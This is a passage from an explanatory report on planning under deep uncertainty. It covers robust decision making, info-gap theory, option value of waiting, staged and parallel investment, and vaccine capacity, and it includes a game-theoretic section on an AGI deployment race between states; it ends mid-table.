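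The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions to make 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from measurements and from evidence of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. The Bureau's model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts looked mainly for failures to meet two requirements. The upstream states had to pass on at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

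Under existing management, the river missed one or both requirements in many futures. The downstream states were vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the average also fell below 13 million during an eight-year drought. In the climate projections, this happened when temperatures rose by at least 2°F and precipitation was less than 105 percent of its historical average, so even a slightly wetter climate could leave too little water. The analysts named this condition "Low Historical Supply" because the river's record already contained such periods, which made it harder to dismiss as a product of the climate models. The upstream states failed in conditions that appeared only in the projections.

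The parties then assembled four portfolios of projects. The first aimed at reliable supply, the second at environmental performance, the third included every project in either of these, and the fourth included only the projects they shared. Each portfolio listed its projects in order of water gained per dollar. Every year in the simulation, a manager checked two reservoir levels and the last five years of flow, and started the next project on the list when the figures fell below set values, so each future produced its own sequence of investments.

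In the futures with declining supply, the reliability and all-inclusive portfolios had the fewest years in which Lake Mead was critically low, and cost between $5.5 and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost only $4.75 to $5.25 billion. The portfolio of common projects held down costs but could prevent fewer failures. These figures don't account for the possibility that some parties might never accept some of the projects in the all-inclusive portfolio.

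Evan Bloom of RAND later compared adaptive plans like these with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before led to the highest regret in dry futures, and building everything led to the highest regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, though they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent likely, the listed projects would probably not be enough, and the states would need measures such as water pricing and water markets. Comparing only the four portfolios would have identified the best of them but not this shortfall.

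Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination were among the options that worked consistently. The basin has since gone ahead with developing the projects with the least regret.

Nuclear power also suits the method, because a reactor takes many years to build and nobody can recover its cost if demand falls short of forecasts. In a 2025 *Energy Policy* paper, Mangin, Bluck and colleagues used RDM to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes, with the United Kingdom as their case. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites that study and proposes RDM for the safety policies of AI companies. Harms from AI, unlike rivers, have no accepted model. Mengesha points out that these harms often lack the clear boundaries of a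 nuclear accident or a disease outbreak, which makes it hard to decide what to simulate.

### Info-gap theory

RDM covers a wide range of futures from the start, while info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, begins with a single best estimate and works outward. The planner sets a minimum acceptable result and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a strategy might miss it. Let U(h) be the set of all values within distance h of the estimate. The robustness of strategy x is the largest h for which the result w(x, u) meets the minimum for every u in U(h), and the planner chooses the strategy with the largest robustness.

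Suppose the fund's best estimate of p, the chance of early arrival, is 30 percent, the chance of the middle future is fixed at 40 percent, and the board requires an expected value of at least 44 points. The institute's expected value is 84 − 100p, which stays at or above 44 until p exceeds 40 percent, so the institute tolerates an error of ten percentage points. The crash programme's expected value is 18 + 90p, which falls below 44 if p is just over one percentage point lower than estimated. General skills scores 47 whatever p is, so the fund chooses it. If the board raises its requirement to 48 points, general skills can never meet it, and the crash programme misses it even if the estimate is exactly right. The institute still meets it if p is up to six percentage points higher than estimated, so the fund chooses the institute.

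Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, considers this kind of switch a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. Someone choosing between a familiar technology and a promising but little-tested one should keep the familiar one if it reliably meets the need, and otherwise risk the new one. Choosing only by predicted results ignores how much less anyone knows about the new technology.

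The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that it tests a plan only near the estimate, which makes it unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. Suppose the technology could arrive in any of the next 40 years and the best estimate is year 10. Plan X fails only if it arrives in year 12 or 13. Plan Y works only if it arrives between year 7 and year 13. Info-gap theory favours Y because it tolerates an error of three years in the estimate while X tolerates only one, even though X works in 38 of the 40 years and Y in seven. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a form of maximin, since it guards against the worst value within each distance of the estimate. This is mathematically correct, but the first objection is more serious.

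In an essay published directly after Sniedovich's note in *Risk Analysis*, Ben-Haim defends working from imperfect models. He argues that no model can fully predict the future, because people learn and change their behaviour, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. Waiting for a better model before acting would therefore lead to paralysis. He adds that a plan that tolerates large errors is often also the one most likely to succeed, and cites evidence of such strategies among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competitors who make better bets drive out those who make worse ones.

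This shows why an estimate is worth using, but it does not answer the example of X and Y. If one plan succeeds in every future where another does, and in some others too, it is at least as likely to succeed. When the plans succeed in different futures, a larger tolerance makes success more likely only if the truth probably lies near the estimate. A planner facing severe uncertainty supposedly cannot judge whether it does. An engineer with a decent estimate of the load on a beam can easily make that judgement, but a board guessing when a new technology will arrive probably cannot.

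Sprenger (2011) raised a similar doubt about basing the analysis on one estimate from one model, and noted that the answer also depends on how a planner measures distance from the estimate. Hayes and colleagues (2013) reviewed the method's uses and concluded that its users should explain why it suits their case. Hall, Lempert, Keller and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies under Uncertainty*, applied the two methods to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions and reached similar though not identical recommendations.

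### Models, ranges and measures

RDM avoids dependence on a single estimate, but it still depends on the model. Every run uses the same equations, so varying the inputs 23,508 times cannot correct an error in the equations. The Colorado model could simulate a falling reservoir but not whether seven states would agree to use less water. Ben-Haim's point about discovery also applies, since a change in how people behave may alter the relationships in the model as well as its inputs. Analysts can run several models where they exist, which helps if the models do not all share the same error.

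The range given to each assumption also affects which option ranks first. In the small example, the institute worked in 60 percent of futures. Suppose general skills met the board's standard in 70 percent, whichever range the analysts used, and so ranked first. Extending the latest arrival date from year 20 to year 40 might then raise the institute's score to 80 percent and put it ahead. A board member who favours the institute would therefore have a reason to ask for the longer range, just as someone drawing up a short list of scenarios can influence the result of a minimax rule.

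Even with the model and ranges settled, the measure of robustness can decide which plan comes first, just as the choice of rule did for the fund. McPhail and colleagues' *Robustness Metrics* (2018) breaks the calculation of a robustness measure into three choices: whether to use raw results or convert them, for instance into regret; which futures to count; and how to combine the results into one number. It compares measures on water supply for Adelaide in Australia, the operation of a lake in Italy, and flood protection for an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine. Rankings tended to agree when one plan was better across most futures or when two measures counted similar futures. They were more likely to conflict when a plan did well in good conditions and badly in poor ones, as the fund's institute does, so analysts who report only one measure in such a case make part of the decision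 themselves.

NESO, Britain's national energy system operator, judges network investments with a tool called Least Worst Regret, a form of minimax regret. A project for NESO warned that the tool might not suit its new long-term network plan and proposed robust Bayesian analysis instead. That approach tests a decision against a set of probability distributions, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, so it uses some information about likelihood that Least Worst Regret leaves out.

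### Evidence that it improves decisions

Agencies use these methods. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American water utilities, has recommended them as best practice for long-term planning, and the Bureau of Reclamation still uses them a decade after its first study. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the Bureau's interest to the 2012 Colorado analysis. Adoption shows that planners find the methods useful, or at least defensible to their critics, but it doesn't show that the river is better managed as a result.

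The analysis also identified dangers that turned out to be real. It found in 2012 that the downstream states were most vulnerable to a combination of two conditions, one of which was a long drought, and the same 2022 account describes the basin's continuing drought as unexpectedly long and severe. The analysis deserves only modest credit for this, because the drought had begun around 2000 and everyone involved already knew about it. Its more specific findings, such as the flow below which the reservoirs fail, would have been hard to reach by argument alone.

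It is much harder to establish whether decisions turn out better. Water managers make such a plan for a basin once, the results take decades to appear, and nobody can observe how the same river would have been managed without the analysis. Many accounts of the method's success, including those of the terrorism insurance vote and the Colorado study, come from RAND researchers who developed or applied it. Lempert's 2019 chapter lists more extensive evaluation of the method's impact and effectiveness as work still to be done.

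## The value of waiting and of reversible choices

So far, the fund has had to commit its whole budget today. Most investors can also keep the money and decide later, and ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out the value of being able to wait, called option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper published the same year by the French economist Claude Henry both made this point about a wild area that someone wants to develop. A developer can build on preserved land next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after the building goes up.

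Suppose a planner must decide whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will value it in twenty years, but expects to know more by then. The usual method uses a best estimate of that value to compare the net benefits of development and preservation. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, restate what the 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry found: ignoring the chance to learn understates the net benefit of preservation and biases the decision towards developing too soon. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, and Henry called it option value. It does not depend on risk aversion, so a planner who cares only about average outcomes should count it too.

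Fisher and Hanemann also give an exact definition. Let V(x) be the expected result of taking action x today if the planner will use whatever information arrives later, and V*(x) the expected result if the planner ignores it. The difference V(x) − V*(x) is the value of future information after action x. Then

option value of preserving = [V(preserve) − V*(preserve)] − [V(develop) − V*(develop)]

Once the land is developed there is nothing left to decide, so the second bracket is zero and the option value cannot be negative.

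Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann's example is a lake that receives polluted water. Algae build up, and nutrients keep cycling between the algae and the lake bed even after the pollution stops. A less desirable fish may permanently replace the trout. An authority that controls the pollution can let it resume if the lake proves to have been in no danger, but one that waits and finds the trout gone cannot undo the damage. Option value here favours acting early, although the money spent on a treatment plant is also sunk, so the planner has to weigh that cost against the possible loss of the trout. The fund has a similar problem, because it can spend its money later but cannot recover ten years in which nobody trained specialists.

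The first proofs of the value of flexibility covered all-or-nothing choices. When a planner instead chooses how much to invest, the case for flexibility can fail if people strongly resist trading benefits in one period for benefits in another. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies this exception but finds that the case holds more widely than economists had recognised.

### What a year's wait is worth

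The standard worked example comes from *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It doubles every dollar figure in Pindyck's earlier widget factory example. The factory costs $1,600, and a widget sells for $200 now and either $300 or $100 next year. The discount rate is still 10 percent.

If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $3,300 at next year's values, and the profit would be $1,700.

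- Build now: −1,600 + 200 + 200 ÷ 0.1 = $600
- Wait, and build only if the price rises: ½ × 1,700 ÷ 1.1 = $773

Waiting is better by $173, which Dixit and Pindyck take as the option value. Siddiqui (2011), in *TIØ 1*, a lecture course on investment in energy markets, expresses the same gain in terms of the factory's cost. A firm free to build now or next year for $1,980 would do as well as one that must build now or never for $1,600.

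The $173 combines a loss from delay with a gain from information. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) considers a firm that commits today to building next year whatever happens. Its plan is worth $545, which is $55 less than building now. Learning the price before deciding adds $227, because the firm avoids an even chance of a $500 loss (½ × 500 ÷ 1.1 = 227). Arrow, Fisher and Henry had this $227 in mind. It stays positive as long as anything remains uncertain, even when the firm ought to build at once, so a firm deciding whether to wait needs the $173, which also counts the loss from delay.

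These calculations assume even odds of a price rise, which the parties may dispute. If the price rises with probability q, building now is worth 2,000q − 400 and waiting is worth about 1,545q, so waiting is better whenever q is below about 88 percent. Directors who put q at 20 percent and directors who put it at 80 percent should therefore both vote to wait, even though they disagree about what the factory is worth.

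The size of the good outcome does not affect the timing either. If the higher price is $500 instead of $300, building now is worth $1,600 and waiting $1,773, so the gap is still $173. The firm builds after good news under both plans, so raising the higher price adds the same amount to each. The plans differ only in the fixed cost of a year's delay and in what happens after bad news. Siddiqui traces this "bad news principle" to the economist Ben Bernanke. With price moves of 50 percent either way, the firm should build at once only if today's price is above $249, although the net present value turns positive at $145. If the price could fall by 75 percent, the threshold would be $388, however far it might rise.

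Uncertainty about cost works the same way. If the price stays at $200 but the cost of the factory moves next year to $2,400 or $800, building now is still worth $600, and waiting is worth $636.

### Paying to keep a choice reversible

Waiting matters because the firm cannot get its money back. Suppose someone guarantees to buy the factory next year for the full $1,600. The firm can build now, collect the first $200, and sell if the price falls. That plan is worth $827, which is $55 more than waiting. The $55 is the cost of a year's delay. The guarantee adds $227 to the value of building now, the same amount that learning the price in advance added to the value of waiting. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* states the general result that uncertainty has no effect on when to invest if the investor can freely reverse the purchase.

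A partial guarantee is much less useful. The firm should build now only if it can resell for at least $1,480, or 92.5 percent of the cost, and few factories hold their value that well. An investor who can rent, lease or borrow equipment may come closer to a full guarantee. The fund could lease the equipment for its crash programme, and a company that rents computing capacity instead of building an AI data centre keeps the same option to stop.

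Smaller purchases also keep choices open. Siddiqui describes a power company whose demand grows by 100 megawatts a year. It can build a 200-megawatt coal plant for $180 million, or a 100-megawatt oil plant for $100 million and another plant next year. Each 100 megawatts costs $19 million a year to run on coal and $20 million on oil. At those running costs, the coal plan costs $579 million over the long run and two oil plants cost $611 million. But the yearly cost of running an oil plant may change to $30 million or $10 million next year. If the company builds one oil plant now and picks the cheaper fuel for the second next year, its expected cost is $555 million. In this example, the freedom to choose again saves more than the larger plant's scale.

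### How far value must exceed cost

In the factory example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. Real prices keep changing, and McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest under those conditions. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park that the government could build at any time but could never remove without lasting damage.

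Let I be the cost of the project and V the present value of its benefits if the investor builds it today. V changes at random from moment to moment, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of V. The investor gives up this income by waiting.

Suppose the investor decides to build when V first reaches some level V*. The gain on that day is V* − I, but the day may be far off. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar due on that day is worth (V ÷ V*)^β dollars now, where

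β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The right to invest is therefore worth (V* − I) × (V ÷ V*)^β. A higher V* makes the gain larger and puts it further off. The two effects balance, and the right is worth most, when

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 percent volatility, β falls to 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times cost. McDonald and Siegel considered the first case quite ordinary, since 20 percent was roughly the stock market's yearly volatility.

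| Volatility | Threshold at 4% payout | Threshold at 8% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × cost | 1.1 × cost |
| 20% | 2.0 × cost | 1.4 × cost |
| 40% | 3.7 × cost | 2.3 × cost |

A project worth exactly its cost has a net present value of zero, so the usual rule treats it as barely worth building. But if the project's value has 20 percent volatility and no upward or downward trend, and the interest rate is 4 percent, the right to build it later is worth a quarter of its cost. The best policy is then to wait until the value reaches twice the cost, which happens only half the time. In the other half, an investor who follows this policy never builds. That investor may look indecisive in hindsight, but most of the option's value comes from avoiding bad projects.

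The formula needs a number for volatility, which raises the problem Knight identified. An oil company can estimate σ from market prices, but the fund's institute has no market price. Raising the estimate of σ from 20 to 40 percent nearly doubles the threshold. The fund can reasonably conclude that a slim positive net present value does not justify an irreversible commitment, but a rule to wait until the value is exactly twice the cost would be falsely precise.

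### Drillers and miners

Oil drilling is a good test of the theory because firms can't recover the cost of a well, and because option prices can be used to estimate how volatile traders expect oil prices to be. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used these estimates and data on drilling in Texas to model when firms should drill, and compared this with when they did. Drilling responded to changes in expected volatility by about as much as the theory prescribes, and a firm that ignored those changes would have lost a significant amount of money. Volatility implied by option prices explained drilling better than backward-looking measures did, so firms seem to have been looking ahead.

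*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that, in Canadian copper mines, the price at which owners added capacity was compatible with the trigger price the theory implies. The theory explained the size of the investments as well as their timing.

Both studies concern firms that sell a commodity at a public price and make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Such a firm can learn the right threshold by trial and error, even if its managers are unfamiliar with β. A public fund that decides once cannot learn this way, so these results are better evidence about how drillers and miners behave than about how well the fund would do by waiting.

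### When waiting is worth little

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the general condition for investing, which is that deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. The fund can apply this condition to its own table.

Suppose the board keeps its budget until it can tell whether the technology is coming early, then funds the crash programme if it is and the institute if it isn't. Suppose also that starting late lowers the crash programme's score from 100 to 70 in the early future, and the institute's score from 60 to 40 in the middle future and from 100 to 95 in the late one. At odds of 30, 40 and 30 percent, waiting has an expected score of 65.5, against 54 for building the institute today. With the middle future fixed at 40 percent, waiting has the highest expected value whenever the chance of early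 arrival is between 15 and 48 percent, which covers the whole range the board was debating. The largest regret from waiting is 30, compared with 55 for general skills. General skills is still the better choice under maximin, but only narrowly, with a worst score of 45 against 40 for waiting.

These results depend on the crash programme achieving 70 points. If the signs of early arrival come so late that it achieves only 30, waiting scores 53.5 and the institute is ahead by half a point. If they come too late for the institute to act, waiting scores 44.5, which is worse than spending the money today on any of the three strategies.

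An investor who waits may also learn nothing, because the information comes only from doing the work. For example, an investor cannot find out what a difficult tunnel will cost without starting to dig. In such cases it can be worth starting, provided the investor can stop after the first phase.

Delay costs more when a project pays well from the start. In the factory example, the firm should build at once if the first widget sells for more than $373 and later prices stay as before. In the continuous version, at 20 percent volatility, raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 percent lowers the investment threshold from 2.0 to 1.4 times cost. A vaccine plant in an epidemic has a very high payout rate in this sense.

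The chance to invest may also disappear. McDonald and Siegel considered a project whose value could drop to nothing without warning, for example because another company brings out a better product. They found that the investor should add the yearly chance of this happening to the interest rate used for discounting and leave the expected growth of V unchanged. A 10 percent yearly chance lowers the threshold from 2 times cost to about 1.5 times. In the two-period example, the firm should build now if there is more than a 22 percent chance that someone else will take the site within the year, because 0.78 × 773 is about 600.

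### A rival who may move first

A fixed chance of losing the site is a simple way to represent competition, but a real rival is making the same calculation. Each firm may want to wait but still build early for fear that the other will build first, which economists call pre-emption. Pre-emption does not always destroy the value of waiting. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two competitors may both hold back when a technology is risky and its value is volatile enough.

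Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a case where the pressure to move first is extreme. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Tan first posted the model in December 2025. It assumes that:

- the two states are identical and indifferent to risk;
- the first to deploy pays a cost I and gets nearly all of the value V, while the other gets a share S, which is close to zero;
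- the system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its makers intend, with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
- otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state the same amount, D, whichever of them caused it.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. A state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π], and for the two states together only if V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D] ÷ π.

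Some invented numbers show how far apart these thresholds can be. Let S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 10.

| V must exceed | If D = 200 | If D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| For leading to beat following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For the leader to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| For both states together to gain | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Suppose V is 40 and D is 200. The state that deploys expects to lose 18, but it expects to lose 40 if its rival deploys instead, so it goes first. Tan calls the values between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region because it raises the second threshold without changing the first. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

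This result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway, just as soon and with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is the default. But suppose that when one state holds back, the other feels less hurried and does more safety research, raising π for its own system from 0.8 to 0.85. The threshold for going first then doubles to 25 with D at 200 and rises to 37.5 with D at 400, so the size of the catastrophe matters again even if restraint by one state makes the other only slightly more careful. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND modelled the choice before a race starts, and found in 2025 that both states can stably hold back if their losses from a catastrophe would exceed the winner's gains. Their disagreement with Tan is largely about whether the states can still influence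 each other.

Mistrust, by contrast, lowers the threshold for deployment. Tan also lets each state believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's. If D is 200 and a state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy a system worth nothing just to stop the rival from deploying one. Both states can hold this belief at once, though at least one of them must be wrong.

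Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the follower were guaranteed 44 percent of the prize in the first column's example, neither state would go first until deployment benefited both. A deposit of 2D, forfeited for deploying without a safety certificate, would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. Reliable monitoring might also help while both states are years from success, since each could see that it had time. Near the end, monitoring could do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

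The model is less useful for deciding how long a state should wait. Its thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, so they don't depend on volatility, and Tan leaves the value of the option to wait as a question for later research. This omission matters most when the prize is less lopsided than Tan assumes. With S at 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for going first rises from 12.5 to 62.5, and the states can learn much more before either feels forced to act.

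## Small bets made in stages

Waiting doesn't help an investor who can learn only by doing the work. Such an investor can instead make a staged bet, splitting the investment into steps and deciding after each one whether to pay for the next. Staging can make a project worth starting even if committing to all of it upfront would lose money on average.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of paying 600, but otherwise pays nothing. The expected payoff is 60, so the project loses 40 on average, and an investor who must commit the full 100 at once should turn it down.

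Now suppose the investor first spends 10 of the 100 on a pilot that shows for certain whether the project will work, and spends the other 90 only if it will. The investor then has a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of gaining 500, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 10 = 41.

Real pilots make mistakes. Let a be the share of good projects that pass the pilot and b the share of bad projects that pass. Then

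expected gain = −10 + 0.1 × a × (600 − 90) − 0.9 × b × 90 = −10 + 51a − 81b

| Pilot | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all 100 committed at once | – | – | −40 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 41 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 20% | 14.6 |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | −25 |

An uninformative pilot passes good and bad projects at the same rate, so a project that passes still has a 10 percent chance of success. Going ahead would cost 90 for an expected return of 60, so the investor should stop whatever the result, and has wasted the 10 spent on the pilot. Bad projects are nine times as common as good ones here, so raising the share of bad projects that pass (b) does more damage than lowering the share of good projects that pass (a) by the same amount. Raising b by ten percentage points costs 8.1, while lowering a by ten costs 5.1.

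A pilot also helps when people disagree about the odds of success. With the fairly good pilot, the staged plan gains on average if the chance of success is above 6.6 percent, and it beats committing everything at once if that chance is below 41 percent. Directors whose estimates are between those figures can all vote for the pilot.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give a more extreme case. A project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. An experiment has a 10 percent chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10 percent and its expected profit to $890. The experiment is therefore worth up to $89, about 80 percent of the project's cost.

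### Several approaches at once

When several approaches may work, the investor can fund them at the same time. If n independent approaches each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five approaches that each have a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

Each extra approach adds less to the chance of at least one success than the one before. The five add 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2 percentage points. If one success is worth 100, a second success adds nothing, and each approach costs 10, the fourth is barely worth funding and the fifth is not.

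Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, considered when the US Air Force should develop rival designs in parallel. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The prototypes had to be cheap for the same reason as the pilot in the earlier example. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, considered trials whose results vary in value, with a few worth far more than the rest, and found that the best number of trials falls as the cost of each trial rises.

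Trying the five approaches one at a time lowers the average cost from 50 to 34, because the investor can stop at the first success. The chance of success is still 67 percent. But if each attempt takes a year, a successful search takes 2.6 years on average instead of one. Running all five at once is worth the extra money only if a year's delay costs more than about 16, roughly a sixth of the prize.

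The 67 percent also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared problem defeats all five, and that each has a 40 percent chance of success if the problem does not exist. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 46 percent. Adding more approaches exposed to the same problem cannot raise it above 50 percent.

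### Which option to try first

An investor who tries options one at a time has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher facing closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and holds an unknown prize, and the searcher keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, z. This is the size of a prize already in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening that box. If opening the box costs c and its prize is x, and the result comes at once, z is the number for which

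c = average of max(x − z, 0)

The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of z and stops when the best prize so far is larger than every remaining z. For a box that holds a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, z = R − c/p.

Suppose an investor has two methods of doing the same job, and each costs 10 to try. The dependable method has an 80 percent chance of being worth 50, and the long shot has a 20 percent chance of being worth 150.

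| Method | Expected gain if tried alone | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30 | 50 − 10/0.8 = 37.5 |
| Long shot | 0.2 × 150 − 10 = 20 | 150 − 10/0.2 = 100 |

An investor who can try only one method should choose the dependable one, but an investor who can try both should start with the long shot. That order has an expected gain of 44, against 42 for the reverse. An investor who starts with the dependable method will always pay to try the long shot too, because even with 50 in hand, the long shot could still bring 100. Starting with the long shot saves the second payment one time in five, when the long shot succeeds. The long shot should still go first if people disagree about its odds, as long as they agree that its chance of success is above 9 percent.

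When results take time, the formula needs a discount factor β, the value today of 1 received when the result arrives:

c = β × average of max(x − z, 0) − (1 − β) × z

Weitzman applies the reservation-price rule to two technologies at an interest rate of 10 percent per period. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with a probability of 20 percent and nothing otherwise. The investor should try omega first because its reservation price is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, less variable and better on average. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, and an investor in a hurry could reasonably ignore so small a difference.

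Weitzman warns that the rule breaks down easily. It assumes that the boxes are independent, that the searcher opens one at a time, and that nobody abandons a half-finished project. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping point can change if the searcher may take an option without testing it. In research, independence is probably the assumption that fails most often, because the failure of one approach usually makes similar ones less likely to succeed. A sensible investor would therefore recalculate the odds after each result.

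### Venture capital as a series of tests

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies in stages. They tie each round of funding to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works or that customers will buy the product. If the results are bad, they can refuse to fund the next round or replace the chief executive.

Kerr and colleagues examined American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. The 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return. The researchers had to estimate the final value of many companies, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

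The investors could not identify the winners in advance. One successful firm, which had invested more than $1 billion, let the researchers compare the scores its partners gave each company at the first investment with the eventual returns, and the correlation was 0.1. The scores cover only companies that the firm funded, so they are little evidence of how well the partners rejected bad ones. But the partners learned far more about the companies they chose from watching what happened after a small investment than from their first opinion.

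Kerr and colleagues also matched companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with others of the same age, size and industry. By 2007, 75 percent of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66 percent of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed two-thirds as many as their whole group had. This fits the theory that investors close weak companies and put more money into strong ones. The comparison cannot show how much of the growth came from staging, since the investors probably picked more promising companies to begin with.

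Investing in stages works best where tests are cheap. Industry observers described internet companies that would once have cost $5 million to set up and now cost less than $50,000, partly because founders could rent computers instead of buying them. Staging suited renewable energy poorly, because a company may have to build a large plant before anyone knows whether its process is profitable. Venture firms briefly invested heavily in biofuels and solar power, then largely withdrew.

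Funding a project in rounds also creates a risk that a sound project will run out of money before the next round. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that such drawbacks can change which industries and periods produce new companies. A public fund can reduce this risk by setting aside money for later stages when it approves a pilot.

### Building vaccine factories before the trial results

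Stages take time, which is their main drawback when every month of delay does great harm. Vaccine companies normally work in sequence, from the laboratory through three phases of human trials to large-scale production. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), they do this partly because later phases cost more and the results of each phase help them decide whether to pay for the next.

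In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed overlapped these steps. It supported six Covid-19 vaccine candidates based on three technologies, and took on financial risk so that companies could start large-scale manufacturing during the trials. Two of the vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2024), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the usual time to develop a vaccine at ten years. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* describes how COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, also paid for manufacturing capacity before the efficacy results.

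A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, C the cost of the factory and D the benefit of having it ready sooner. Building early gains D with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

If the vaccine has a 20 percent chance of success, D must be more than four times C. In *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) estimate that getting the capacity to make one course of vaccine per year three months sooner was worth about $1,000 to the world, and they use a baseline cost of $10 for that capacity. On those figures, building early would pay even if the only candidate had a 1 percent chance of success, although the gain shrinks once other vaccines are likely to succeed.

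A company has much less reason to build early. Prices ranged from $6 to $40 a course, and a company gains little from speed if it would receive the same price three months later, so the money had to come from governments.

Economists disagree about how much the speed was worth. Athey and colleagues estimate that building capacity three months early gained the world $3.0 trillion, which is close to simple multiplication because they assume that the pandemic cost $1 trillion a month. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated the harm more cautiously. In February 2021 they compared the capacity funders had paid for before approval with none, and with the larger amount they recommended based on their model.

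| Capacity built before approval | Benefit to the US | Benefit to the world | Projected end of US vaccination | Projected end of world vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
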